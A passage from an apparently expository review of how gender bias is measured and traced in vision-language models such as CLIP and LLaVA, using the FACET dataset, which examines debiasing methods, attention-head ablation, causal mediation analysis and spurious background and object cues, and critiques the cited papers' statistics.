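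ImageNet mostly tests object recognition, though, and the method treated only 0.1% of its queries as sensitive, compared with 99.8% on FACET. The method therefore separates pictures of people from pictures of objects, but these tests don't show whether it can distinguish searches for people that need debiasing from those that don't. It even treats "a photo of a male doctor" as sensitive. This did little damage on FACET, where the share of top-10 results with the requested gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Without the reward for matching the query, it fell to 53.2%.

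The paper doesn't report how often the people in the FACET results had the right profession, which is the accuracy measure that matters most to someone searching for doctors. In a separate test with captioned photographs from Flickr, the method found the correct image slightly more often than the original CLIP did, which is reassuring. Sensitive queries also take about 100 times as long, at half a second each, which may be acceptable for a single search but not for a service that handles thousands at once.

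### Which gender mix is right?

Hall and colleagues want men and women to have equal chances of appearing in the results. The best argument for an equal split is that a search for "engineer" mentions no gender, so the user has given no reason to favour either. Search results also influence what people think an engineer looks like, and a girl who sees only men may conclude that the job isn't for her. An equal split needs no outside statistics, and it doesn't reproduce the habits of the people who took or captioned the photographs. However, Han and colleagues warn that an equal split may not suit every task.

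Others might prefer results that match the gender split in the workforce. People use pictures to learn about the world, and a page with equal numbers of male and female electricians would give a false impression of the trade. This target doesn't depend on what a photo company had in stock, unlike the mix in the pool. But someone has to choose a country and a year, and FACET's photographs come from many countries. Classes such as backpacker have no workforce. Hall and colleagues compare their results with US employment figures but keep the equal split as their target.

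The argument for using the pool's gender mix as the standard is that it separates the model's bias from any imbalance in the photographs. A model that ranks images without regard to gender should reproduce the pool's mix, so if it returns a larger share of men, the excess comes from the model. This is probably the right standard for someone searching their own photo album, because they want to find their pictures rather than a balanced selection of them.

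However, Lian and colleagues' definition of MaxSkew has a flaw on a dataset with many professions, because it compares the results with the gender mix of the whole pool. Annotators could tell the gender of 857 of FACET's nurses, 535 women and 322 men. A perfect search for nurses would return all of them and nobody else, so 62% of the results would be women. Since women make up only 23% of the pool, this search would get a MaxSkew of 0.99, far worse than a random ranking.

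The better comparison is with the gender mix among nurses in the pool. Face datasets lack the profession labels needed for this, but FACET has them. This seems the best target for testing a model, since a perfect search would score 0. A company may still want its image search to show equal numbers of men and women, and it can rearrange the results to do so. That is a decision about what users should see, and a model whose results need rearranging isn't necessarily biased.

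### Equal results don't imply equal recall

Suppose a pool contains 100 male and 100 female doctors, and the top 100 results for "a photo of a doctor" show 50 of the men and 50 of the women, so MaxSkew is 0. In a classification test, the same model might recognise 70 of the men as doctors but only 55 of the women, because the other 45 women score slightly higher for "nurse". The search can't reveal this gap because it never compares the scores for "doctor" and "nurse".

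When a profession has more people of one gender, a search can return equal numbers of men and women only by finding a larger share of the smaller group. To return 200 male and 200 female nurses from FACET, it must find 62% of the men but only 37% of the women. If it found the same share of each, 62% of the results would be women.

The two kinds of test have also given opposite results. When Hall and colleagues had CLIP choose between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope", it was 14 points more accurate for women, but its searches returned more men. A model can therefore match women to text more accurately and still rank them lower, although choosing a pronoun is a different task from recognising a profession.

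Debiasing can also affect the tests unequally. The closed-form method cut MaxSkew by 42% on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, but the average recall gap on FACET by only 7%. Some of that difference may come from the datasets. Lian and colleagues report no search results for FACET, and Han and colleagues report no recall by profession, so it is unknown whether either method would improve both measures on the same photographs.

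## Tracing gender differences to parts of the model

The debiasing methods for search alter CLIP's vectors without first finding which part of the model produces the gender difference. Other researchers look for that part. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) compared whole encoders on VisoGender photographs and found that CLIP's image encoder was more biased than its text encoder. In PaliGemma2, a generative model, the text encoder was more biased. Researchers who use FACET have looked at much smaller parts, down to single attention heads.

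### Attention heads in CLIP

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, published in March 2026, examines the image encoder of ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. The encoder cuts a picture into 256 patches and processes them in 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads. These are small units that collect information from some of the patches. One head might mainly respond to colour and another to texture.

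Each of the 384 heads adds its output to a running total, so the final image vector is a sum of contributions from the heads and the encoder's other components. Researchers can therefore compare one head's contribution with a text vector, such as the one for "woman".

The researchers searched for heads that carry information about gender in four steps:

1. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of that profession.
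2. They compared this average with text vectors for the profession and for demographic groups. The vector for women, for example, combines phrases such as "female person" and "feminine face".
3. They kept a head if its average matched one demographic group clearly better than the next and had at least some similarity to the profession.
4. They tried 2,400 combinations of cut-offs for step 3. For each one they neutralised all the heads that passed, and they chose the combination that reduced gender differences most without lowering accuracy.

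This left four heads, all in the last three layers. The researchers neutralised heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's contribution to each image vector with its average contribution over all images. The head then adds the same thing to every vector, so it can't help distinguish one image from another.

The first three steps only identify heads that might contribute to the gender differences. Most of FACET's nurses are women, so a head's average for nurses can resemble "woman" because the head correctly represents the gender of the people pictured. Ablation tests whether the head also affects which profession the model chooses.

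### Cramér's V

The recall gap counts only correct answers. This audit uses Cramér's V, which takes every label into account. For each profession, the researchers counted how often men and women received each label and calculated the counts they would expect if gender made no difference. Then, for two groups:

χ² = sum over all labels and both groups of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

V = √( χ² ÷ number of people )

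V is 0 if men and women receive every label at the same rate, and 1 if they share no labels. Suppose a model recognises 70 of 100 male doctors and 55 of 100 female doctors, and calls the rest nurses. The recall gap is 15 points and V is 0.15. If it recognised 60 doctors of each gender but called the other men soldiers and the other women nurses, the recall gap would be zero and V would be 0.63.

Since V can't be negative, chance alone pushes it above zero. If a fair model spread its answers for 360 doctors over 15 labels, V would typically be about 0.2. A moderate V for a single profession can therefore be due to chance, so the researchers also tested each profession for statistical significance.

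### Female doctors labelled as nurses

The model labelled 64.3% of the photographs correctly. The table shows the five professions with the highest V among the 19 with significant gender differences. Recall is in percent. The last column gives the wrong label with the largest reported difference between men and women, and how often each group received it.

| Class | V | Recall, men | Recall, women | Gap | Wrong label (men / women) |
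|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.450 | 44.9 | 83.1 | −38.2 | Doctor (20.1 / 3.1) |
| Doctor | 0.399 | 37.2 | 13.4 | 23.8 | Nurse (39.4 / 78.2) |
| Laborer | 0.298 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 14.9 | Farmer (9.6 / 22.1) |
| Craftsman | 0.279 | 41.5 | 31.6 | 9.9 | Seller (14.2 / 38.6) |
| Ballplayer | 0.255 | 82.4 | 33.3 | 49.1 | Tennis player (3.4 / 30.0) |

CLIP labeled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and only 13.4% as doctors. It also labeled slightly more male doctors as nurses than as doctors, so it seems to overuse "nurse" in general. Some of these "nurse" labels may be right, since the annotators were also guessing from the photograph.

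Ballplayers have the largest recall gap in the table but the lowest V, because V also depends on the number of men and women. The percentages suggest that the group included only 30 women. With equal numbers of men and women, the same recall figures would give a V of about 0.5 or more. Ranking professions by V gives less weight to those with few men or few women. This helps avoid chance findings, but it can also rank a profession with a large gap low.

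### Why the 2023 test showed no such gap for doctors

In the 2023 test of CLIP, "doctor" wasn't among the ten largest gaps in either direction, so any gap in favour of men was at most 1.4 points. In this test, the gap is 23.8 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, especially since the two tests share many photographs, but the tests differ in several other ways.

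The most obvious difference between the two tests is the model. The 2023 test used a small CLIP model from OpenAI, while this audit used a larger one trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-text pairs. Different training data could easily produce a different association between women and nursing. Earlier results for nurses also suggest this, since the open-source OpenCLIP had a larger gender gap than OpenAI's model.

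The labels differ too. The researchers removed ten classes, including "patient", because they attracted many wrong predictions. A doctor whom the model would have called a patient must now get another label, and "nurse" is an obvious candidate. The researchers also represented each profession by several phrases, and those for "nurse" include "healthcare worker" and "caregiver", which fit most doctors. The classifier probably used these phrases, which could explain why it labelled so many men as nurses.

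The scoring may also differ. In 2023, if a person had two classes, such as doctor and nurse, a model got credit for predicting either one. The later paper mentions no such rule. If only the primary class counted, some answers that were correct under the 2023 scoring would have been marked wrong.

Finally, the audit used 25,416 images, but only about 21,000 FACET photographs have a single labelled person, so at least 4,000 of the images must have more than one. The paper doesn't explain how each of these was assigned one profession and one gender. If a photograph shows a doctor and a nurse, "nurse" is a reasonable answer even if the assigned label is "doctor".

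My guess is that the model and the phrases matter most, but nobody has tested this. One could find out by running both models with the same labels, phrases and photographs, then changing one thing at a time.

### Neutralising the four heads

Neutralising the four heads lowered the audit's overall V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. As a control, the researchers neutralised four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times. V stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy fell slightly to 64.2%.

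It is unclear what the overall V of 0.381 represents. When the researchers chose the cut-offs, they averaged V over the professions with significant differences. But the five highest values average only 0.336, so the average over all 19 can't be 0.381. The overall figure for age has the same problem. Perhaps both figures come from one table with all the professions pooled. In that case, V partly reflects the different jobs that men and women have in FACET, and even a perfect model would score above zero.

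The results for single professions are easier to interpret. The next table shows the effect on doctors, based on 180 men and 179 women. The numbers after V are percentages.

| Neutralised heads | V | Men: "doctor" | Men: "nurse" | Women: "doctor" | Women: "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
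| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.8 |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

The recall gap fell from 23.8 to 8.7 points, almost entirely because the model correctly labelled about 29 more of the 179 female doctors. This is good evidence that information in these heads causes part of the confusion between doctors and nurses, which a recall gap alone can't establish. The model still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

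Most of the effect comes from head 4 in layer 23, the final layer. A separate method also linked this head to gender. It selects, from a set of 3,545 descriptions, those that best explain how a head's output varies between pictures, and the ones selected for this head included "A photo of a woman".

For craftsmen, ablation raised women's recall from 31.6% to 41.1% but lowered men's from 41.5% to 38.6%, so a gap of 9.9 points in favour of men became one of 2.5 points in favour of women. V fell only from 0.279 to 0.220, because the model still labelled women as sellers at twice the rate of men.

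Recall for nurses fell by 5.4 points, probably because the signal that made CLIP mislabel female doctors as nurses also helped it recognise female nurses. Of the 19 professions, 11 improved, 7 got worse and 1 stayed the same. The researchers therefore present ablation as a way to find causes and advise against using it to remove bias.

#### Selecting and testing on the same photographs

The researchers chose the cut-offs by their effect on V and then reported V on the same photographs. With 2,400 attempts, some combination will look good by chance. They acknowledge this risk but argue that the search set only the cut-offs and that a separate calculation ranked the heads. They also cite the random control.

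The control is weaker than it looks, because the random heads were not also searched for the best result. Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop in V. If the effects of random sets of heads have a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 sets would typically lower V by about 0.007, much less than the observed 0.019. This comparison is rough, because larger sets would vary more. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the search excluded any combination that lowered accuracy. Choosing the heads on half of the photographs and testing them on the other half would have avoided this selection bias.

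#### Age

The same procedure worked much less well for age. Only seven professions had significant age differences at the start. Ablating three heads lowered V from 0.224 to 0.222, and V rose slightly for guards, the profession with the largest difference. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and ablation did not change the figure for older guards.

The researchers suggest that information about age may be spread over more of the network, but they concede that their ranking method may be worse at finding it. The test for guards was weak because it included only 29 older people.

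### Swapping activations in generative models

A generative model has a language model as well as an image encoder, so a gender difference could arise in more places. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) traced bias through vision-language models using causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular part of a system. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, published in September 2026, applies the method to single layers.

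The researchers asked each model two questions about each photograph, one naming the gender the annotators had perceived and one naming the other. For a man labelled as a nurse, the questions would be "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" and "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" They used 500 FACET photographs per model and recorded how strongly the model favoured "yes".

Suppose the score for "yes" is 0.52 with the right gender and 0.40 with the wrong one. The total effect of changing the gender is −0.12. The researchers then ask the wrong-gender question again, but in one layer they mix in activations (internal values) from the right-gender question. If the score rises to 0.48, the indirect effect through that layer is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08. The direct effect is the remainder, −0.04. The main experiments used a mixture of 40% right-gender and 60% wrong-gender activations.

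In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the total effect was −0.116. The indirect effect was −0.038 in the first language layer, −0.069 in the middle one and −0.076 in the last. In a more detailed analysis with 100 photographs, most of the increase occurred early. The indirect effect doubled from −0.040 to −0.080 between the fifth and tenth of the 32 layers, then stayed at about −0.070 to −0.075.

#### What the effects measure

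A perfect model would have a total effect of −1, because it would answer "yes" to the right gender and "no" to the wrong one, so the total effect doesn't measure bias. The small effect for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that the model often ignores the word "male" or "female", or doesn't recognise the profession. The calculation also pools photographs of men and women, so it can't show whether the model does worse on one than the other.

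The reported indirect effect is about −0.04 in every vision layer, a third of the total effect. This is puzzling because LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question. Its activations should be identical whichever gender the question names, so swapping them should change nothing. The first language layer has almost the same value, which suggests that something in the procedure adds about −0.04 everywhere. If so, only about half of the effect in the last language layer is specific to that layer.

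This also casts doubt on the paper's comparison between models. The researchers conclude that the image encoder plays a larger role in LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, where the encoder's layers account for 44–48% of the total effect, but this conclusion relies on the same kind of swap. In InstructBLIP, another generative model, the effect in the vision layers was practically zero, as one would expect.

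The units are also inconsistent. The paper describes all effects as differences in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. But an appendix gives LLaVA-1.5's total effect as −0.115 in probabilities and −0.89 in logits, so the main figures for this model appear to be in probabilities. InternVL3.5's total effect is −4.94, which can't be a difference in probabilities. Comparing the sizes of these effects across models is therefore misleading.

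#### The factual bias score

The paper also reports a "factual bias score". Its formula averages the probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a lower score should be better. But when the researchers test interventions, they count a rise in the score as a reduction in bias. They also warn that a model that defaults to "no" would inflate the score, although under the formula, more "no" answers would lower it.

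The paper's interpretation would make sense if the score were the share of "no" answers to questions with the wrong gender. But an appendix attributes a high score to the model's tendency to answer "yes" to "factual prompts", which seem to be questions with the right gender. No single definition of the score fits all three descriptions.

The "counterfactual bias score" is the average after the swap. Subtracting it from the factual score should give the indirect effect, according to the paper's formulas. The difference for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model is 0.402 − 0.116 = 0.286, but all the reported indirect effects are negative. The researchers interpret differences between the two scores as evidence of hidden associations, which seems premature while it is unclear what the scores mean.

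#### Sensitive layers as targets for repair

To test whether changing a layer with a large indirect effect also changes the model's bias, the researchers reduced some of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in each of six layers of LLaVA-1.5. The table shows how much the factual bias score rose from its starting value of 0.326.

| Layer | Indirect effect | Weights reduced by 10% | By 30% | By 50% |
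|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language layer | −0.038 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| Middle language layer | −0.069 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Last language layer | −0.076 | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.153 |
| First vision layer | −0.039 | 0.194 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Middle vision layer | −0.040 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.158 |
| Last vision layer | −0.040 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest indirect effect, but changing it did almost nothing. The researchers report a correlation of only 0.33 between the indirect effect and the change in the score at a 30% reduction, and conclude that the indirect effect doesn't identify the best layers to change. The correlation calculated from the figures in the table is weaker, about 0.18. But with only six layers, a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.9. The experiment therefore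 doesn't support choosing layers by their indirect effect, but it can't rule out a strong relationship.

The changes are also hard to explain. In five of the six layers, a 10% reduction raised the score at least as much as a 50% reduction did. In the last vision layer, the size of the reduction made no difference. The researchers suspect that the intervention never reached this layer, but if so, the score shouldn't have risen by 0.161. Some other difference between the two measurements may have caused the rise, and it could affect the other vision layers too.

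Depending on what the score measures, reducing the weights of the last language layer made the model either accept the wrong gender more often or answer "no" more often. Neither result would show that the model treats men and women more equally. Measuring recall separately for men and women before and after each change would have been more informative.

### Which parts of the picture the model uses

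*Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) compared an internal measure with accuracy for men and women. Ji, Jia and colleagues asked four LLaVA models yes/no questions about professions in FACET photographs and identified the parts of each photograph that contributed most to the answer. They then asked about the person's gender, first with the whole photograph and then with only those parts.

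The model gets a higher fairness score if it can no longer identify the gender, because the parts it used to judge the profession probably contained little information about gender. The models tended to rely on clothing, posture and background for female nurses, and more on the face for male nurses.

For each of the four models, Ji and colleagues took the 12 professions with the largest accuracy gaps between men and women. In all 48 comparisons, the gender with the higher accuracy also had the higher fairness score. Doctors are not on any of the four lists, but nurses are on all of them, with gaps of 7 to 16 points in favour of women.

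However, larger gaps in accuracy didn't always come with larger differences in fairness scores. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model was 63 points more accurate for female dancers than for male ones, but the fairness scores differed by only 0.015. For electricians, the accuracy gap was 30 points and the scores differed by 0.39. Ji and colleagues suggest that the same part of a picture can contain information about both gender and profession, which their method can't separate.

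The 48 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the four models are closely related and FACET has very few women in some of the professions. It has only seven female electricians, for example, and electricians are on three of the lists.

The scoring could also make a model that tends to say "yes" look fair even if it doesn't ignore gender. If a model agrees that the selected parts show a man and then agrees that they show a woman, it gets the highest fairness score, because Ji and colleagues treat its first answer as a guess.

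Even a perfect match wouldn't show that attention to gender causes the errors. A model might attend to a male nurse's face because it has failed to recognise his uniform. The ablation of CLIP's heads is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the model and observed different answers.

### Associations that don't reach the answer

Internal measurements can also reveal associations that don't appear in a model's answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* tested four models on more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, for instance because they wore full protective gear. When pressed slightly to choose, the models answered "male" even for occupations with a strong female stereotype, but internally they often associated the picture with women. This female signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded before the answer,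 while the male signal kept growing to the end.

The internal results suggest that these models did learn to associate nursing with women, and that the later layers are a better place to look for why their answers don't show it. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the models had never learned the association, and might try to add more female nurses to the training data. The association could still appear in answers to a different question, such as one that asks for a profession instead of a gender.

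But only the answer matters to a blind person who asks an app which people in a picture are doctors. A strong internal association with gender doesn't harm that person if the model still recognises male and female doctors equally well, but even a weak association can if the scores for "doctor" and "nurse" are close. After changing a head or a layer, a developer therefore still has to measure recall for both genders, preferably on photographs that weren't used to choose the change.

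## Whether the scores measure gender or the surroundings

In some widely used photo collections, a program can guess whether a picture shows a man or a woman more accurately than chance, using only the picture's average colour. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reduced each photograph to its average red, green and blue values and trained a simple classifier on those three numbers. Given one picture of a man and one of a woman from the COCO collection, it would pick out the woman's 58% of the time. This probably works because many of the men in COCO are on grassy sports fields and many of the women appear close up.

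Other cues predicted gender more accurately. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture scored 75%, since skateboards and ties tend to appear with men, and hair dryers and handbags with women. Another scored 71% on pictures in which a rectangle covered the whole person. Meister and colleagues don't claim that such cues are necessarily harmful, and they advise against trying to remove them all. They examined one method meant to hide gender and found that 77% of the pixels it removed came from the background, which a model may need to recognise what the picture shows.

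In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota and colleagues asked whether such cues distort the results of bias tests. They call these cues spurious features, meaning things in the image other than the person's gender that tend to occur with one gender. They drew equal numbers of men and women from FACET, reduced each photograph to one kind of information and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

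| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Objects: a list of what a detector found | 70.6% |
| Background: the photograph with the person blacked out | 62.1% |
| Colour: the photograph shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels | 57.0% |
| Lighting: a similar grid showing brightness | 49.9% |

The result for objects partly reflects the mix of professions in FACET. Because nurses are much more common among the women, more than 80% of the nurses in a balanced sample would be women. A classifier that recognised professions from people's tools could use that imbalance to guess gender. We therefore can't tell from the 70.6% whether male and female nurses appear with different objects, which is what would matter for the recall gap in that class.

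The background score may also include information about the person, because blacking someone out leaves a dark shape that shows how large they were in the picture. Meister and colleagues found that women filled more of the frame in COCO, and that the size and position of the box around a person were enough for a score of 58%.

### Direct effect and total difference

Gender can influence a model's answer through the person's appearance or through surroundings that differ between men and women. In photographs, these differences don't necessarily come from the people themselves, because photographers and photo companies also decide who appears where.

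Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, explain the distinction with a case from the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s, the university's graduate school admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a total difference of 9 points. Within departments, women did about as well as men, so the direct effect of gender was close to zero. The overall difference arose because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

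For a model that answers "yes" or "no" about a person, the same two quantities are:

total difference = Σ [ P(yes | man, b) × P(b | man) − P(yes | woman, b) × P(b | woman) ]

direct effect = Σ P(b) × [ P(yes | man, b) − P(yes | woman, b) ]

Here b is a kind of surroundings, such as an office, and the sums run over all kinds. P(b | man) is the share of pictures of men that have surroundings b, and P(b) is the share of all pictures that have them. The direct effect compares men and women in the same surroundings.

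Suppose a model answers "yes" for 60% of people in offices and 40% of people outdoors, whatever their gender. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women are in offices, and the rest are outdoors, it answers "yes" for 54% of the men and 48% of the women. The total difference is 6 points, but the direct effect of gender is zero. Now suppose the model also answers "yes" 6 points more often for women in any surroundings. Both rates are then 54%, so the model looks fair even though gender directly affects its answers.

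Plečko and Bareinboim stress that purely statistical measures can't separate these paths, even with unlimited data. Hirota and colleagues therefore edited the surroundings and measured bias again.

### How the scores changed on FACET

For generative models, they used YGap, the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women, on 81 questions about personality, skills and jobs. They then made four kinds of edit, each in three strengths. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. In a check with 200 heavily edited pictures, people still identified the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. The effect of an edit is the relative change in YGap:

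relative change = 100 × | original YGap − YGap after the edit | ÷ | original YGap |

Blacking out 10% of objects changed the YGap of Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by 41%, and a weak blur changed it by 104%. The same edits changed the YGap of EAGLE, a model of similar size, by 1% and 20%. Colour edits changed the YGap by at most 14% on FACET, and lighting edits changed it by less than 10%. The next table gives the YGaps themselves, in percentage points.

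| Model | Original | 10% of objects masked | 30% masked | Weak blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | −1.62 | −1.32 | −0.73 | −2.01 | −1.81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | −1.70 | −1.52 | −1.47 | −1.57 | −2.13 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.81 |
| InternVL-2.5 (8B) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (7B) | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −1.10 |
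| EAGLE (8B) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Hirota and colleagues also tested CLIP and related contrastive models by searching gender-balanced sets of photographs for 182 phrases. They scored the gender mix of the top 1,000 results with MaxSkew. Masking 10% of objects on FACET changed this score by 7% to 22%, depending on the model, and a weak blur changed it by 4% to 13%.

These changes look smaller when we convert the scores into shares of men and women. For ViT-B/32, the small CLIP model from the 2023 test, masking 10% of objects lowered MaxSkew from 0.160 to 0.127. If every search had the same skew, the more common gender's share of the results would have fallen from about 58.7% to 56.8%.

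The edits also changed which models looked least biased. Among the models other than InternVL, whose YGap was too close to zero for the analysis, Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap on the original photographs but the second largest after 20% or 30% of the objects were removed. Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure how models respond to spurious features rather than gender bias itself.

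### How far the edits support this conclusion

The experiments show convincingly that a bias score can depend on things other than the person, but they are much weaker evidence that the surroundings create the bias.

A relative change is large whenever the original gap is small. Qwen2-VL's 104% change after a weak blur is a change of 0.67 percentage points. Masking 30% of objects changed its YGap by 0.45 points, or 69%, and LLaVA-1.5's by 0.89 points, or 55%. Qwen2-VL therefore appears less stable in relative terms, although its score changed about half as much. Hirota and colleagues exclude gaps below 0.5 points for this reason, and Qwen2-VL's original gap of 0.65 is just above that limit.

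The change in ranking has a similar weakness. Only 0.07 points separated Qwen2-VL, EAGLE and mPLUG-Owl3 on the original photographs. The paper gives no margins of error for these gaps, so even the original order could be due to chance.

Each YGap in the table also seems to combine the signed gaps from all 81 questions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the source of the questions, reports gaps in both directions. InternVL's YGap of 0.00 could therefore hide large differences on individual questions. Where most of the gaps cancel, a small shift on a few questions could also produce a large relative change in the YGap.

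#### Blurring the background made the gaps larger

The relative change doesn't show whether a gap grew or shrank. If backgrounds had created the gaps, blurring the backgrounds should have made them smaller. But under the strong blur, the YGaps of all six generative models moved further from zero. MaxSkew also rose for all five contrastive models, for example from 0.176 to 0.201 for SigLIP.

One explanation is that the backgrounds in FACET partly hide a gap in how models respond to people. Another is that a blurred background makes the person stand out, so the model relies more on their appearance than it normally would. Either way, the 104% change for Qwen2-VL is not the share of its bias that came from the background.

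The results for objects fit the paper's explanation better. Masking 30% of them brought YGap closer to zero in four of the five models with a measurable gap, and lowered MaxSkew in all five contrastive models. Objects were also the best clue to gender. But the edits occasionally covered part of a face, so masking may also have removed some information about the person.

Masking could also shrink a gap by making models less certain. If a model changed 20% of its "yes" answers to "unsure" for each gender, its YGap would fall by 20% even if objects had not contributed to the original gap. Reporting the shares of "yes" and "unsure" answers before and after each edit would help rule this out.

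#### Stronger edits didn't always have a larger effect

For mPLUG-Owl3, a weak blur reduced the size of the gap by 63%, a medium blur increased it by 7% and a strong blur increased it by 53%. This pattern is hard to explain if blurring only removes the background's influence gradually, because a stronger blur would then usually have a stronger effect.

Another irregular result is probably a mistake in the paper, which lists relative changes of 41%, 2% and 69% in Qwen2-VL's YGap when 10%, 20% and 30% of objects are masked. The published YGap after masking 20% is 1.20, which implies a change of about 85%, not 2%.

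#### The edit itself can change the gap

Hirota and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if surroundings are unrelated to gender, editing them should leave the answers for each gender, and therefore the gap, about the same. A large change would then indicate that surroundings and gender are related.

The argument depends on the edit preserving the overall mix of surroundings. Blurring every background changes that mix by replacing ordinary scenes with ones that may be rare in the original set. Suppose men and women appear in exactly the same places, and a model outputs "yes" for 60% of the men and 50% of the women. If it outputs "yes" for 55% of each group once the background is blurred, YGap falls from 10 points to zero, a relative change of 100%, even though the surroundings had no connection with gender.

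Across features and datasets, better predictors of gender tended to cause larger changes when edited. The correlation was 0.31 for generative models and 0.54 for contrastive ones, explaining roughly 10% and 29% of the variation. Some of this correlation may reflect how drastic the edits were. The lighting edits changed brightness by at most 30 steps on a scale of 255, which is mild compared with blacking out a third of the objects.

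On PHASE, another of the four datasets, lighting predicted gender with 60% accuracy, almost as well as the background did on FACET. But lighting edits never changed a reported YGap on PHASE by more than 6%. The edits may be too mild to have much effect, whether or not lighting correlates with gender.

Changed answers alone aren't evidence of gender bias either. Blurring the background changed LLaVA-1.5's answer from "no" to "yes" on whether one person could become a salesperson. If such changes were equally common for men and women, YGap would stay the same. A search can also return almost entirely different people with a similar gender mix. Blurring left only one of SigLIP's top ten results for "A photo of an unkind person" in place, but its average MaxSkew on FACET rose by only about a tenth.

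### Evidence about the profession

Whether a background or an object is relevant depends on the question. A guitar isn't evidence of whether its owner is selfish, but it is the main reason for calling someone a guitarist. We therefore can't use the YGap results to determine how much of a recall gap comes from spurious features.

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* took more care to separate the effect of gender from that of the rest of the picture. The researchers worried, for example, that a model might credit people in suits with more skills, which would look like gender bias if more of the men wore suits. They cropped group scenes to single people and used another model to remove pictures that showed a recognisable job. Hirota and colleagues kept the full FACET photographs because people use these models on whole scenes.

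That choice makes some of the job questions hard to interpret. One is whether the person would be better suited to be a laborer. Laborers make up about 7% of the men in FACET and 4% of the women. A model that answered "yes" only for people visibly working as laborers would get a YGap of about 3 points on this question, even though it treated male and female laborers the same.

It is also somewhat unclear who "this person" refers to. Hirota and colleagues say they used only FACET pictures without multiple people, and count 28,785 of them. But only about 21,000 FACET pictures have a single labelled person, so thousands of the 28,785 must show at least two people.

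The same editing method could still help explain recall gaps. Suppose a model recognises 80% of doctors who wear a stethoscope and 30% of those who don't, regardless of gender. If 80% of the male doctors and 50% of the female doctors in a test set wear one, recall is 70% for men and 55% for women, and the 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how often they wear stethoscopes.

Masking every stethoscope would close the gap, but only by lowering recall to 30% for everyone. A more useful test would compare doctors who wear a stethoscope with those who don't, or edit only details unrelated to the profession, such as the colour of a wall.

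### Which difference matters to users

A blind patient who asks an app to find the doctors in a picture is affected by the total difference in results between men and women, whatever its cause. If the app leaves out women, its answer is just as misleading when the reason is that fewer of them wear stethoscopes as when the reason is their gender.

The developer needs to know the cause of the errors to fix the app. If the model misses doctors who aren't wearing stethoscopes, teaching it to recognise them would help, but removing information about gender wouldn't. If it confuses female doctors with nurses even when everything else in the picture is the same, the developer would need to weaken its association between women and nursing.

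Plečko and Bareinboim draw a related distinction from discrimination law. Disparate treatment is the use of a protected characteristic, such as sex, in a decision, and it corresponds to a direct effect. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another, which the law may allow if the practice is necessary for the business. A total difference can therefore be a legitimate concern even if gender has no direct effect.

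The total difference on FACET may not carry over to other photographs, because it depends on which pictures the photo company had and how Meta selected them. Photographs from a hospital where every doctor wears the same uniform would have a different mix of cues, and perhaps a much smaller difference.

### Trying to isolate the direct effect

Weng and colleagues hid the people in pictures instead of blurring the background. They tested GLIP, a model that detects objects, and added up the differences in its false detection rate between pictures of men and women across all kinds of object. Hiding the people cut this total by 32.6% on COCO and 13.0% on the smaller PASCAL-SENTENCE dataset, so most of the difference remained when the person's gender wasn't visible.

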